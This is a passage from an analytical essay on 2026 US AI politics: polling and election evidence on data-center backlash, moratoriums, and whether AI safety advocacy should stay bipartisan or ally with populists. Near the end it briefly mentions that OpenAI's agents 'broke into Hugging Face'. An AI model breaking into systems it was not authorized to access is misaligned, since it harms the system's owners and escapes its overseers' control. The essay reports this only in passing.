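| PF Global for Politico | Opposed to a data center within three miles | 28% (January 2026) | 41% (July 2026), 50% (October 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | Mostly bad for quality of life nearby | 30% (January 2026) | 49% (August 2026) |
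| Pew Research Center | Mostly bad for home energy costs | 38% (January 2026) | 50% (August 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | Mostly bad for the environment | 39% (January 2026) | 54% (August 2026) |

The 21-point difference between Heatmap and Politico in October probably comes from the answer choices in each poll. In July, about a third of Politico's respondents neither supported nor opposed a nearby data center, while only 15% were undecided in Heatmap's September 2025 poll.

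Some of the increase happened because more people had heard of data centers. The share of Pew's respondents who had not fell from 25% in January to 12% in August. Among those who had, the share who thought data centers were bad for energy costs rose from 51% (38 ÷ 75) to 57% (50 ÷ 88), a rise of 6 points, or half the increase in the table. The same calculation for quality of life gives a rise from 40% to 56%, nearly as large as the overall change. Much of the new concern about energy bills may therefore have come from people who were just learning about data centers, while people who already knew about them came to think much worse of their effect on quality of life.

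The October decline in opposition was mostly among Republicans. Their support in Heatmap's series rose from 23% in August to 34%, and their opposition fell from 66% to 58%. Trump loudly defended data centers over those months, saying in August that communities that refused them would end up "backwards and poor." The shift suggests that some Republicans followed him on data centers, though they may also have been reacting to Democratic attack ads. The polls on his "hoax" posts about AI safety had no comparable results from the same question before and after.

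### The moratorium spreads

Most Democrats rejected a data center moratorium when Sanders proposed one in late 2025. A year later, *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues), an analysis by the left-wing outlet More Perfect Union, reported that at least 47 people who had campaigned for a federal moratorium won seats in Congress, which is less than a tenth of the total. Support was more common among winning governors. Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security consultancy, counted 12 supporters of bans or moratoriums among the 34 governors whose victories AP had called by November 6.

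These politicians don't all support the same measure. The national bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez has no end date. Governor Hochul's pause in New York, the first to cover a whole state, lasts one year and applies to large data centers.

Some Republicans then backed pauses too. In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted to make the state the "epicenter of AI development," announced a halt. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes it as a stop to new state permits, while Slade and colleagues describe a pause on connections to the power grid during an energy audit. The watchdog group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut down its automatic permitting system. The same month, Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, supported a "pause" on construction, for which Politico gave no end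 date.

| Moratorium | What it would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | New AI data centers nationwide | Until Congress meets the bill's conditions |
| Kathy Hochul (D), New York | Large new data centers | One year |
| Greg Abbott (R), Texas | New permits or grid connections | During a state audit |
| David Jolly (D), candidate for governor of Florida | New construction | Until the state has studied the effects |
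| Emporia, Kansas | "High-impact" data centers | 10 years |
| A local measure in Maine | New data centers | 180 days |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Jolly's plan. His opponent, Byron Donalds, defended AI's importance to the country but said he did not want a data center near voters' homes or his own.

A moratorium in one state may only move construction to another, and the industry warns that places that refuse data centers will lose tax revenue. Moving a project elsewhere satisfies residents who want quiet or water for their cattle, but it may not help those who want lower electric bills, because several states often share a power grid. Slowing AI down would require many states to act at once or a federal law, and companies could still build abroad. Action by many states at once is now plausible. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoriums could affect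 about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity, as International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reported.

### A first trial in 2025

Democrats had tried milder versions of the message a year earlier. Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia after calling on technology companies to pay their "fair share" for the power grid. In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill won with a plan to make data centers help pay for grid improvements and renewable energy. Two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, unseated Republicans on the Georgia commission that sets utility rates, after Hubbard complained of "sweetheart deals" for big technology companies. In *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, Goldman (2025) thought the issue had resonated but noted that no exit poll had covered it.

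Georgia is the most interesting of the three because voters were complaining about rates, and setting rates is the commissioners' main job. But it is weak evidence that campaigning against data centers wins elections, because voters whose bills have gone up have a reason to replace the commissioners whatever caused the increase.

### November 2026

Sherrod Brown made data centers a large part of his successful campaign to return to the Senate. His advertisements called Senator Jon Husted the "face of data centers" and blamed him for $2.5 billion in tax breaks from his time as Ohio's lieutenant governor. In August the Republican Senate campaign committee warned the industry that the issue could lose Husted the election. Husted sponsored a bill that would have asked states to consider protecting customers from higher power bills, but it failed in the Senate.

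In Texas, Gina Hinojosa called Abbott's halt a pause "in name only" and promised her own moratorium on data center approvals and construction. She beat him and will be the state's first Democratic governor in more than 30 years. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected state agriculture commissioner since 1986, told AP that his pledge to fight data centers was critical to his victory because ranchers everywhere were worried about water.

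*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Manny Rutinel won Colorado's 8th congressional district after a campaign centered on his support for state AI laws. In Michigan's 7th district, William Lawrence, who had opened his primary campaign with an advertisement about stopping data centers, unseated Republican Representative Tom Barrett.

The biggest surprise was South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham there after running ads about "Data Center Darline." Building the Future, a super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million on the race through two campaign arms in the last weeks. Brad Carson of Public First concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you." The spending is poor evidence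 for his conclusion, because the group entered the race when Graham was already in trouble. Andrews also campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools.

Carson's allies made stronger claims. Alex Bores, who had lost his own primary in June, called an alliance with the worst of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign." Shaunna Thomas, who founded Guardrails Alliance, said the story of the data center revolt "could not be clearer." Casar called the results the "early tremor" of an earthquake. All three had spent the year arguing that opposing the industry was good politics, so they would probably have interpreted almost any Democratic victory this way.

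### What else was going on

Trump was the most unpopular president to enter a midterm election since Harry Truman in 1946, according to The Irish Times' *US midterm polls show a blue surge. Can we trust them?* (2026), which blames the war with Iran and high prices. In a mid-October Verasight survey of 2,028 people, 39% named prices or inflation as the country's most important problem, KJZZ's *Poll* (2026) reported. Registered voters preferred a Democrat for Congress by 52% to 41%. Garofalo, whose newsletter criticizes corporate subsidies, thinks the data center revolt mattered but adds that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway (*The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, 2026). Many voters in exit polls called data centers a major factor, but AP did not count them among the top issues for most voters.

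Some Republicans took the popular position on the issue, and their results are a rough test of how much it mattered. Abbott halted new projects and lost. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, changed his views on data centers while running for the Senate and also lost. Rogers supported a pause and lost to Abdul El-Sayed. Two Democrats toughened their positions after pressure from their Republican opponents, and both won. David Crowley, running for governor of Wisconsin, came out for a moratorium he had opposed. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania tightened his policy after his opponent accused him of favoring technology companies.

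If data centers had decided these races, at least some of the Republicans who changed sides, or who attacked first, would probably have won. Perhaps voters didn't believe them. Trump praised data centers throughout the campaign, and Politico found that 47% of people would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data center, but only 36% would be more likely to support a Republican who did. Republicans may therefore have gained little by switching. If so, the issue had some influence, but its effect depended partly on what voters already thought of the two parties.

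### Comparisons that might isolate the effect

A list of winners can't show that an issue won votes unless we also have some idea of how similar candidates did without it. Slade and colleagues report that 17 of the 47 new or returning members who supported a federal moratorium took their seats from Republicans, but don't say how many supporters lost. Flipped seats near data centers would also be weak evidence, because a party that did well in competitive districts would win many of them anyway. Allen and Baustin (2026), in *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way*, found more than 200 data centers under construction in dozens of those districts.

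Newsweek made a similar mistake. It scored members of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters. It did not report what share of the winning Republicans were boosters. Many of them must have been, because Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers.

The most detailed comparison of places with and without data centers comes from Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns against data centers. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports that the group examined 1,540 counties in 16 states. It found that counties with large data centers shifted 2.2 percentage points further toward Democrats than other counties in the same state. The pattern appeared in 25 of the 27 races for governor and senator that the group studied.

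Developers do not choose counties at random, though, and they may prefer places with growing suburbs, which could have moved toward Democrats for other reasons. Humans First adjusted for such differences most thoroughly in counties that Trump had won by at least 20 points and where a project was still only proposed. After adjusting for past voting, population, race and other factors, it found that those counties had shifted an extra 1.1 points toward Democrats. The group says its findings show an association, not a cause.

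In strongly Republican counties with large data centers, the Republican vote fell by 1.1% more than in comparable counties, while the Democratic vote did not change significantly. This looks more like Republicans staying home than switching sides. But in a county that normally votes 65% to 35% Republican, that drop would cut the party's lead by only about half a point. The unadjusted gap for such counties was 2.1 points, so something else must have contributed, perhaps a Democratic gain too small to detect or differences between the counties.

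An effect of 2 points could decide a close Senate race, but an extra shift of 2.2 points in every South Carolina county would have covered only about an eighth of Trump's margin there. Voters in counties without data centers saw the same statewide advertisements and may also have paid higher electric bills. If the issue moved them too, comparing the two groups of counties would understate its influence.

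Surveys also show a shift toward Democrats near data centers. In polls by The Economist and YouGov, the share of people living within about a mile of a data center who planned to vote Democratic rose from 54% in May to 61% in October. The national share rose from 53% to 55%, according to Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026), so the increase was 5 points larger near data centers. Few people live that close to one, though, so the sample was probably small. The group may also have changed over the summer as more people learned that they lived near a data center.

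*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), a Talking Points Memo article by University of Massachusetts researchers, draws on their August survey of 1,000 adults. Opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for other differences between respondents. The title overstates this evidence, because a single survey cannot show whether people changed parties over data centers or already planned to vote Democratic and adopted the party's view. In the text, the researchers write only that Republicans' ties to the industry "may have contributed" to their defeat.

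A stronger test would compare counties that developers chose for data centers with counties they seriously considered but turned down. The two groups should be alike in land, power supply and politics, so if counties with announced projects swung more, the difference would be hard to explain by anything other than the projects. To measure the effect of the advertising, researchers could compare neighboring counties in different television markets, where similar voters saw different amounts of it.

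For now, the most reasonable conclusion is that campaigning against data centers helped Democrats a little, perhaps enough to change the result in the closest races. Trump's unpopularity and the cost of living better explain a victory on that scale.

### Data centers and frontier rules

Local ballot measures show more directly what voters think of data centers, because the questions carry no party label. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) reports that voters in 10 states decided 41 such measures on November 3 and chose to limit development in 40, by an average margin of 49 percentage points. Strongly Republican Edgewater, Florida, and strongly Democratic Alhambra, California, both voted for prohibition. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 where a project was already under way and local leaders argued that restrictions would reduce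 revenue. These places aren't typical of the country, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. In Emporia, for example, residents had to collect signatures.

None of the 41 measures concerned frontier AI, and the laws that safety advocates want would not have addressed the complaints behind the measures. Requiring developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, for example, would not reduce their need for electricity and water. A data center moratorium could slow frontier AI by limiting the supply of computing power, but it would also delay data centers unrelated to frontier models and would not require anyone to test models before release.

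The distinction also applies to the winning candidates. Brown attacked tax breaks, and Tucker talked about water. Rutinel campaigned on AI laws, but Colorado's main AI law is not about frontier models. Bores and Scott Wiener wrote laws on frontier models, but both ran in heavily Democratic districts. The November results are therefore almost no test of whether a frontier safety law wins Republican votes.

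Members of Congress also treat the two subjects differently: data centers are becoming a partisan issue, while AI safety, by Newsweek's scorecard, is not. Democrats averaged 1.97 on data centers, 1.67 points below Republicans, but the two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security.

The winners' first plans are also mostly about data centers. Two days after the election, Crowley said he was considering rules that would make data center developers disclose their water and energy use, get a community's support and keep their power costs off other customers' bills. These rules would not prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model.

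## Would AI safety gain or lose by joining one party or the populists?

By the end of 2026, Democrats were campaigning against data centers and Trump was defending them. Advocates of frontier AI rules disagree about whether their cause should become partisan too. Some think it needs Republican votes and should keep its distance from the left. Others think it needs popular anger and that worrying about partisanship has kept the movement small.

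### The argument for belonging to neither party

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute, but she also posts often about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people start to wonder how real the asteroid is. The essay compares her to safety advocates who say AI could kill everyone and then spend the week commenting on housing and campus culture.

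Advocates who want to regulate some of the world's richest companies can't avoid politics, and the essay doesn't tell them to. It separates "load-bearing" politics, such as licensing and treaties, from "hobby politics," which is everything else. Under its proposal, safety organizations would endorse candidates only over AI safety, if at all, their public figures would keep their views on other causes to themselves, and they would look for champions in both parties.

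The wider case for staying nonpartisan depends on three premises:

- Lasting rules and treaties need support from both parties.
- An issue that belongs to one party stalls.
- Working closely with the left would make AI safety belong to the Democrats.

### Can one party pass lasting rules?

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. Democrats will have 56 seats, so a treaty with China would need at least 11 Republican votes if all 100 senators voted. A president can join some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can leave them. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way. Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again.

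The objectors have a better case with ordinary laws. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 without a Republican vote, and it has survived many repeal attempts. But Democrats had the presidency, and they had the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster when the Senate first passed the bill. They will have neither in 2027. A budget bill can avoid the filibuster, but only for provisions about taxes and spending. Democrats could someday use one to tax AI companies, but probably not to make them hire safety auditors.

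The first premise therefore follows almost directly from vote counts until January 2029, while Trump can veto bills, and is weaker after that. Advocates who expect dangerous systems within two years have the most reason to accept it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks some measures could win 70 or more Senate votes, such as a law requiring companies to stop China from stealing their models. He would also fund the federal office most likely to regulate AI through bills that keep the government running, which are hard for a president to veto. He doubts these steps would be enough.

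In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argues that partisan pressure might move Trump himself. Trump retreated on tariffs and on his immigration crackdown in Minneapolis, both times under heavy criticism from Democrats. According to the post, a partisan who adopts a popular position looks better without making the position look worse.

These examples are less encouraging than they seem. Trump also kept to unpopular policies, including the war with Iran, so a list of his retreats leaves out the counterexamples. Falling markets had also pushed him to back down on tariffs, whereas a pause in AI development would probably make them fall. The post acknowledges that getting him to risk the stock market would be exceedingly difficult.

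A party-line AI law might also be easier to repeal than the Affordable Care Act, because millions of people would notice losing their health insurance, while hardly anyone would notice the end of an audit requirement until something went wrong.

### The climate analogy

The second premise relies heavily on the example of climate change. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* notes that climate activists had a message for everyone, but the issue still became partisan. The paper blames industries that spent decades presenting climate change as a pet issue of the left, remedies that resembled what the left already wanted, and activists who took up every other cause as well.

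American opinion on global warming divided along party lines late. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, roughly half of Democrats and half of Republicans said its effects had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. Votes in Congress also became more partisan.

| Year | Proposal | Result | Division by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Senate resolution opposing a climate treaty that exempted developing countries | Passed 95–0 | None |
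| 2003 | Senate bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions | Failed 43–55 | Six Republicans in favor |
| 2009 | House bill to cap emissions | Passed 219–212, then died in the Senate | Eight Republicans in favor, 44 Democrats against |
| 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act, with large clean energy subsidies | Passed the Senate 51–50 | No Republicans in favor |
| 2025 | Budget law that cut back many of those subsidies | Passed the Senate 51–50 | No Democrats in favor |

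The essay is right about the role of industry, since oil, coal and car companies campaigned against the Kyoto climate treaty in the 1990s. But it overstates the effect of attaching other causes to climate policy. The gap between the parties' voters on climate was already wide in 2008, more than a decade before progressives proposed a Green New Deal that combined climate policy with a job guarantee and health care. In those earlier years, the country's best-known climate advocate was Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president. Climate history is therefore stronger evidence against having a party leader as spokesman than against taking positions on other issues, such as zoning.

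The history of climate policy only partly supports the claim that issues stall when they become partisan. Climate policy was already stuck before voters divided over it by party. In 1997, every senator who voted opposed the kind of treaty that diplomats were about to negotiate in Kyoto. The largest US climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, passed in 2022, when the parties were far apart on the issue. Republicans undid much of it within three years, in the same budget bill from which the Senate removed a proposed ban on state AI laws. Partisanship therefore did not prevent a large climate law, but it made the law easier to undo.

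AI safety advocates would prefer to repeat the bipartisan agreement on protecting the ozone layer. In 1988 the Senate voted 83 to 0 to approve the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-destroying chemicals. A small number of companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were feasible. A small number of companies also make frontier AI, but a company that wants a more capable model has no harmless substitute.

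A third possibility is that AI safety becomes more partisan but legislation continues, as happened with gun control. After activists who opposed gun control took over the National Rifle Association's annual meeting in 1977, Republican states made it easier to carry guns and Democratic states made it harder. The same pattern would do less damage to AI safety than it did to gun control, because a developer has to obey California's law to do business there, wherever its headquarters are. But a Republican Congress could preempt that law.

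### Who ties AI safety to the left?

Opponents have been casting AI safety as partisan with little help from safety groups. A White House memo accused the effective altruism movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families," according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). David Sacks has called organizations tied to the movement a "Doomer Industrial Complex." Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, traces much of this campaign to industry insiders and political groups, whose online allies say that warnings about AI serve a left-wing or globalist agenda. Johnston, a critic of the industry, concedes that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too.

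It is odd to cast effective altruists as agents of the left. A former Biden official quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* said that Washington's left thinks they are "the devil." Their distance from the left gave them little protection from political attacks. In *the devil you know*, Leicht asked why Sacks attacked safety advocates more than he attacked populists who are far more hostile to technology. Part of his answer was that safety advocates had no allies among Republican officeholders. On this view, gaining Republican allies would help them more than distancing themselves from Democrats.

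Their choice of allies can still make the accusation more believable. Dossier's *The ‘Trust and Safety’ Regime Wants Its Power Back* describes AI safety as a plan to bring back online censorship. Its main evidence is that the founders of Guardrails Alliance, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, have long worked for or funded progressive causes. That description is fair to the two founders, but it fits the wider movement poorly. The White House also opposed a Utah Republican's safety bill in February, and Guardrails Alliance did not exist until June, so the group can't have been the reason.

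A few conservatives have resisted the association. A senior editor wrote The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI* to make the "embarrassing confession" that Ezra Klein, a liberal *New York Times* columnist, was correct about the danger. The confession put him at odds with his own magazine's executive director. He changed his mind about AI despite Klein's politics, and many readers won't make that effort. Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, a couple who have long worked in Republican politics, are trying to make it unnecessary by recruiting conservative parents and faith leaders, as they explain in Shapira, in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*

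Avoiding the left has also had drawbacks. Catherine Bracy, the progressive writer, complained that AI safety groups "seem to save their harshest critiques for us." A commenter on the LessWrong essay argued that people worried about AI joined for-profit labs because they lacked the left's suspicion of commercial motives, and so contributed to the AI race. The essay's writer replied that much of the left considers AI a scam, so an alliance would be with people who reject the movement's main premise. That description fits some left-wing writers better than it fits Sanders, who in February met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known proponents of the extinction argument.

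### Ordinary supporters and angry ones

Transformer's article argues that the movement can't win without ordinary people. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them men. In a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among every demographic group's worries about AI. Alex McCoy, who leads outreach to the left for Humans First, told Transformer that large protests will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He calls these symptoms of the same disease, a few unaccountable billionaires with too much power.

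*I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) argues for an outright alliance with the populist left. The writer, a former campaign manager for New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, now advises Guardrails Alliance. The writer reasons that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction would also reduce AI companies' profits, so Anthropic would resist it as much as OpenAI would, and that the people with practice at beating corporations are unions and left populists. Anthropic's support for an expensive law would refute this argument, but its support for SB 53 doesn't, because SB 53 costs large companies little.

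Leicht opposes building a popular movement. He told Transformer that a campaign that tries to cover everyone's concerns could drop extinction risk, the one concern safety advocates exist to raise. He thinks the advocates' best assets are expert credibility and the public's general support for regulation, and that a clumsy movement could lose both. Campaigns against data centers illustrate his concern about extinction risk, because even if they stop construction, better algorithms can still make models more capable, as the Center for AI Safety notes in *AISN #85*.

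The populists have a better election record than the bipartisan Public First network, but this is weak evidence about which strategy is better. All 11 candidates whom Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance targeted in 2026 lost, Gage found, while 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, according to NDTV Profit. Democrats made large gains that year, so a group that attacked vulnerable Republicans would have had a good record regardless of its message. Public First also spent most heavily on a difficult primary.

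Anger is also hard to direct. After the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home in April, many people outside the AI field celebrated online. The suspect had posted 34 messages in the public chat group of PauseAI, which condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with John Sherman, its new head of public engagement, after clips surfaced of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

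Transformer responds that political organizing gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate activism did not produce the violence one might expect. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because blame for climate change is spread over thousands of companies and nearly everyone who drives, while AI populists blame a handful of famous executives. Contact with a peaceful group did not stop the suspect, though we can't tell from one case whether organizing makes attacks more or less likely.

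Wiblin expects the public to be much angrier after the next serious incident. Until now, legislators have tried to improve safety while interfering with companies as little as possible. He thinks angry voters might want interference for its own sake, and that most of the legislators involved would know little about AI, so he wants people to draft good bills now.

For the next two years, safety advocates will probably gain from working with populists on particular bills and lose from making AI safety a test of party loyalty. Populists bring voters and volunteers that safety groups lack, but in a party fight the movement could lose Republican votes that it can't replace before 2029. Different organizations can work with different allies, as Guardrails Alliance and the Steinhausers already do, if Republicans don't assume the most partisan group speaks for all of them.

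### Do leaders or voters move first?

Whether advocates can keep AI safety out of party conflict depends partly on how issues become partisan. Carmines and Stimson argue in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (1986) that the process starts with politicians. They studied racial desegregation, on which the parties had not offered clearly different policies for much of the twentieth century. In 1964 most Republicans in Congress voted for the Civil Rights Act, but the party then nominated Barry Goldwater for president, who had voted against it.

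Carmines and Stimson describe four steps. Politicians in the two parties begin to act differently on the issue. Voters notice that the parties now stand for different things. They then come to like one party more or the other less, and some change parties. Carmines and Stimson thought the same process applied to other issues and countries.

Alan Abramowitz and Kyle Saunders give voters a larger role. They argue that politicians made the differences between the parties clearer from the 1970s to the 1990s, and that voters who already had consistent liberal or conservative views moved to the party that matched. Their 2005 paper, *Exploring the Bases of Partisanship in the American Electorate*, used election surveys from 1952 to 2004 and found that ideology predicted a person's party better than membership in social groups did. Saunders applies this to AI and expects voters to divide according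 to their existing commitments, regardless of who runs AI policy.

Saunders is defending his own theory and overstates how much the two accounts differ. In both, politicians have to take distinct positions before voters can respond, and some voters change parties. The useful question is which changes more, people's opinions about AI or their party.

Take 100 voters, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Suppose 40 of the Democrats and 30 of the Republicans want stricter regulation of AI, which is close to the 80% and 61% in October's Reuters/Ipsos survey. The gap between the parties is 20 percentage points. It could double in two ways:

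- **Voters follow leaders.** Ten Republicans decide they no longer want regulation. Support among Republicans falls to 20 out of 50, or 40%, and total support falls from 70 voters to 60.
- **Voters sort themselves.** Five Republicans who want regulation become Democrats, and five Democrats who oppose it become Republicans. Support is now 45 out of 50 among Democrats (90%) and 25 out of 50 among Republicans (50%), but total support is still 70.

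Surveying the same people in 2026 and 2028 would show who had changed their mind and who had changed party.

### What each theory predicts for 2028

If party leaders take positions on AI before their voters do, the forecast depends on the presidential nominees. Suppose JD Vance wins the Republican nomination and opposes binding rules while the Democrat campaigns on them. In September, many adults trusted neither party on AI, and many Republicans had no opinion of Trump's AI policy. Both groups should shrink as people learn where the parties stand, and Republican support for regulation should then fall. If Republicans such as Hawley and Thune keep disagreeing with the White House, voters will get no clear signal, and the partisan gap in support for regulation should stay about the same.

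If voters sort themselves, AI should divide them most where it touches older disagreements, such as taxes, inequality and the environment, and least over keeping AI under human control, which both parties' voters already want. Few people would change parties over AI alone by 2028, because few rank it as their top issue. Views on AI also don't match the existing coalitions well. City Journal's *Building Public Support for Artificial Intelligence* cites a study by the polling firm Echelon Insights that sorted voters into seven groups by their views of 13 industries. The two groups that like AI make up 30% of voters, and the magazine, which wants a pro-AI majority, concludes that its side can't build one along party lines.

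| What to look for by 2028 | If voters follow leaders | If voters sort themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Republican support for regulation | Falls if the nominee opposes it | Falls only as supporters leave the party |
| National support for regulation | Falls if more Republicans drop it than Democrats adopt it | Changes little |
| Widest gap between the parties | Wherever the nominees disagree most | Taxes, inequality and the environment |
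| Number who see no difference between the parties on AI | Drops before opinions change | Drops before people change parties |

The evidence so far is mixed. Republican opposition to nearby data centers fell while Trump was defending them, which fits the theory that leaders move first, but most Republicans did not adopt his view that AI risk is a hoax. Competition with China is a poor test because both theories predict that the parties will divide over it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the American lead. Republican leaders are stressing that lead, and many of their voters cared about staying ahead of China before AI became an issue.

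Stimson's later work leaves room for both theories. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, which he co-wrote with Atkinson, Coggins and others, attributes most of the changes in opinion it studies to changes in which party governs. But it reports different patterns where parties give no cues or where another division matters more. AI safety may be in that position until the presidential primaries, which give politicians a strong reason to take sides. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* predicted a short opening for policy after the midterms, then "political chaos" once the primaries began.

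The two theories also support different parts of the advice in *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*. If leaders move first, champions in both parties are the best protection, since the process starts with a split among politicians. If voters sort by ideology, it matters more that advocates don't present AI safety as part of a liberal package.

### Evidence from 33 parliaments

Other countries offer a partial comparison. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national legislatures, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation, then used a language model to select the speeches about work, which left 5,317. The model agreed with a human reader on whether a speech was relevant in 97.8% of 538 test cases.

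Parties gave the subject similar amounts of attention but described it differently. Among speeches with a clear view of AI's effect on work, about nine in ten from the radical left called it a threat, while roughly 80% to 86% of those from conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties called it an opportunity. A speech could call it both. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often.

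Compensation for workers who lose their jobs made up only 2.3% of the responses politicians proposed, although research on automation had led political scientists to expect arguments about it. Investment and support for adopting AI made up 55.2%, regulation and restriction 21.8%, and training 20.6%. The radical left was the only party family that mostly wanted to regulate or restrict AI. Greens were evenly split, and social democrats leaned toward adoption despite their ties to unions.

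The radical right is the most surprising case, because its parties' speeches about AI resembled those of the mainstream right. Earlier studies had found that workers threatened by automation were more likely to vote for radical right parties. In the United States, Hawley and Steve Bannon have been much more hostile to the industry. If their wing of the Republican Party keeps its influence, a nonpartisan strategy may be easier in the United States than in many of these countries.

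The division between left and right appeared in many countries without American super PACs or a large AI safety movement. That suggests politicians will divide over AI along existing ideological lines whatever safety advocates do. But the study covers work, and its largest group of speeches on regulation concerned copyright and creative industries. The data also end three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they can't show how legislators would divide over loss of control.

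Chueri and Törnberg also found that parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favor investment, even after controlling for ideology, country and year. The study can't show that taking office causes the difference. If it does, some Democrats who demand strict rules while Trump is president will want weaker ones when they are responsible for the economy.
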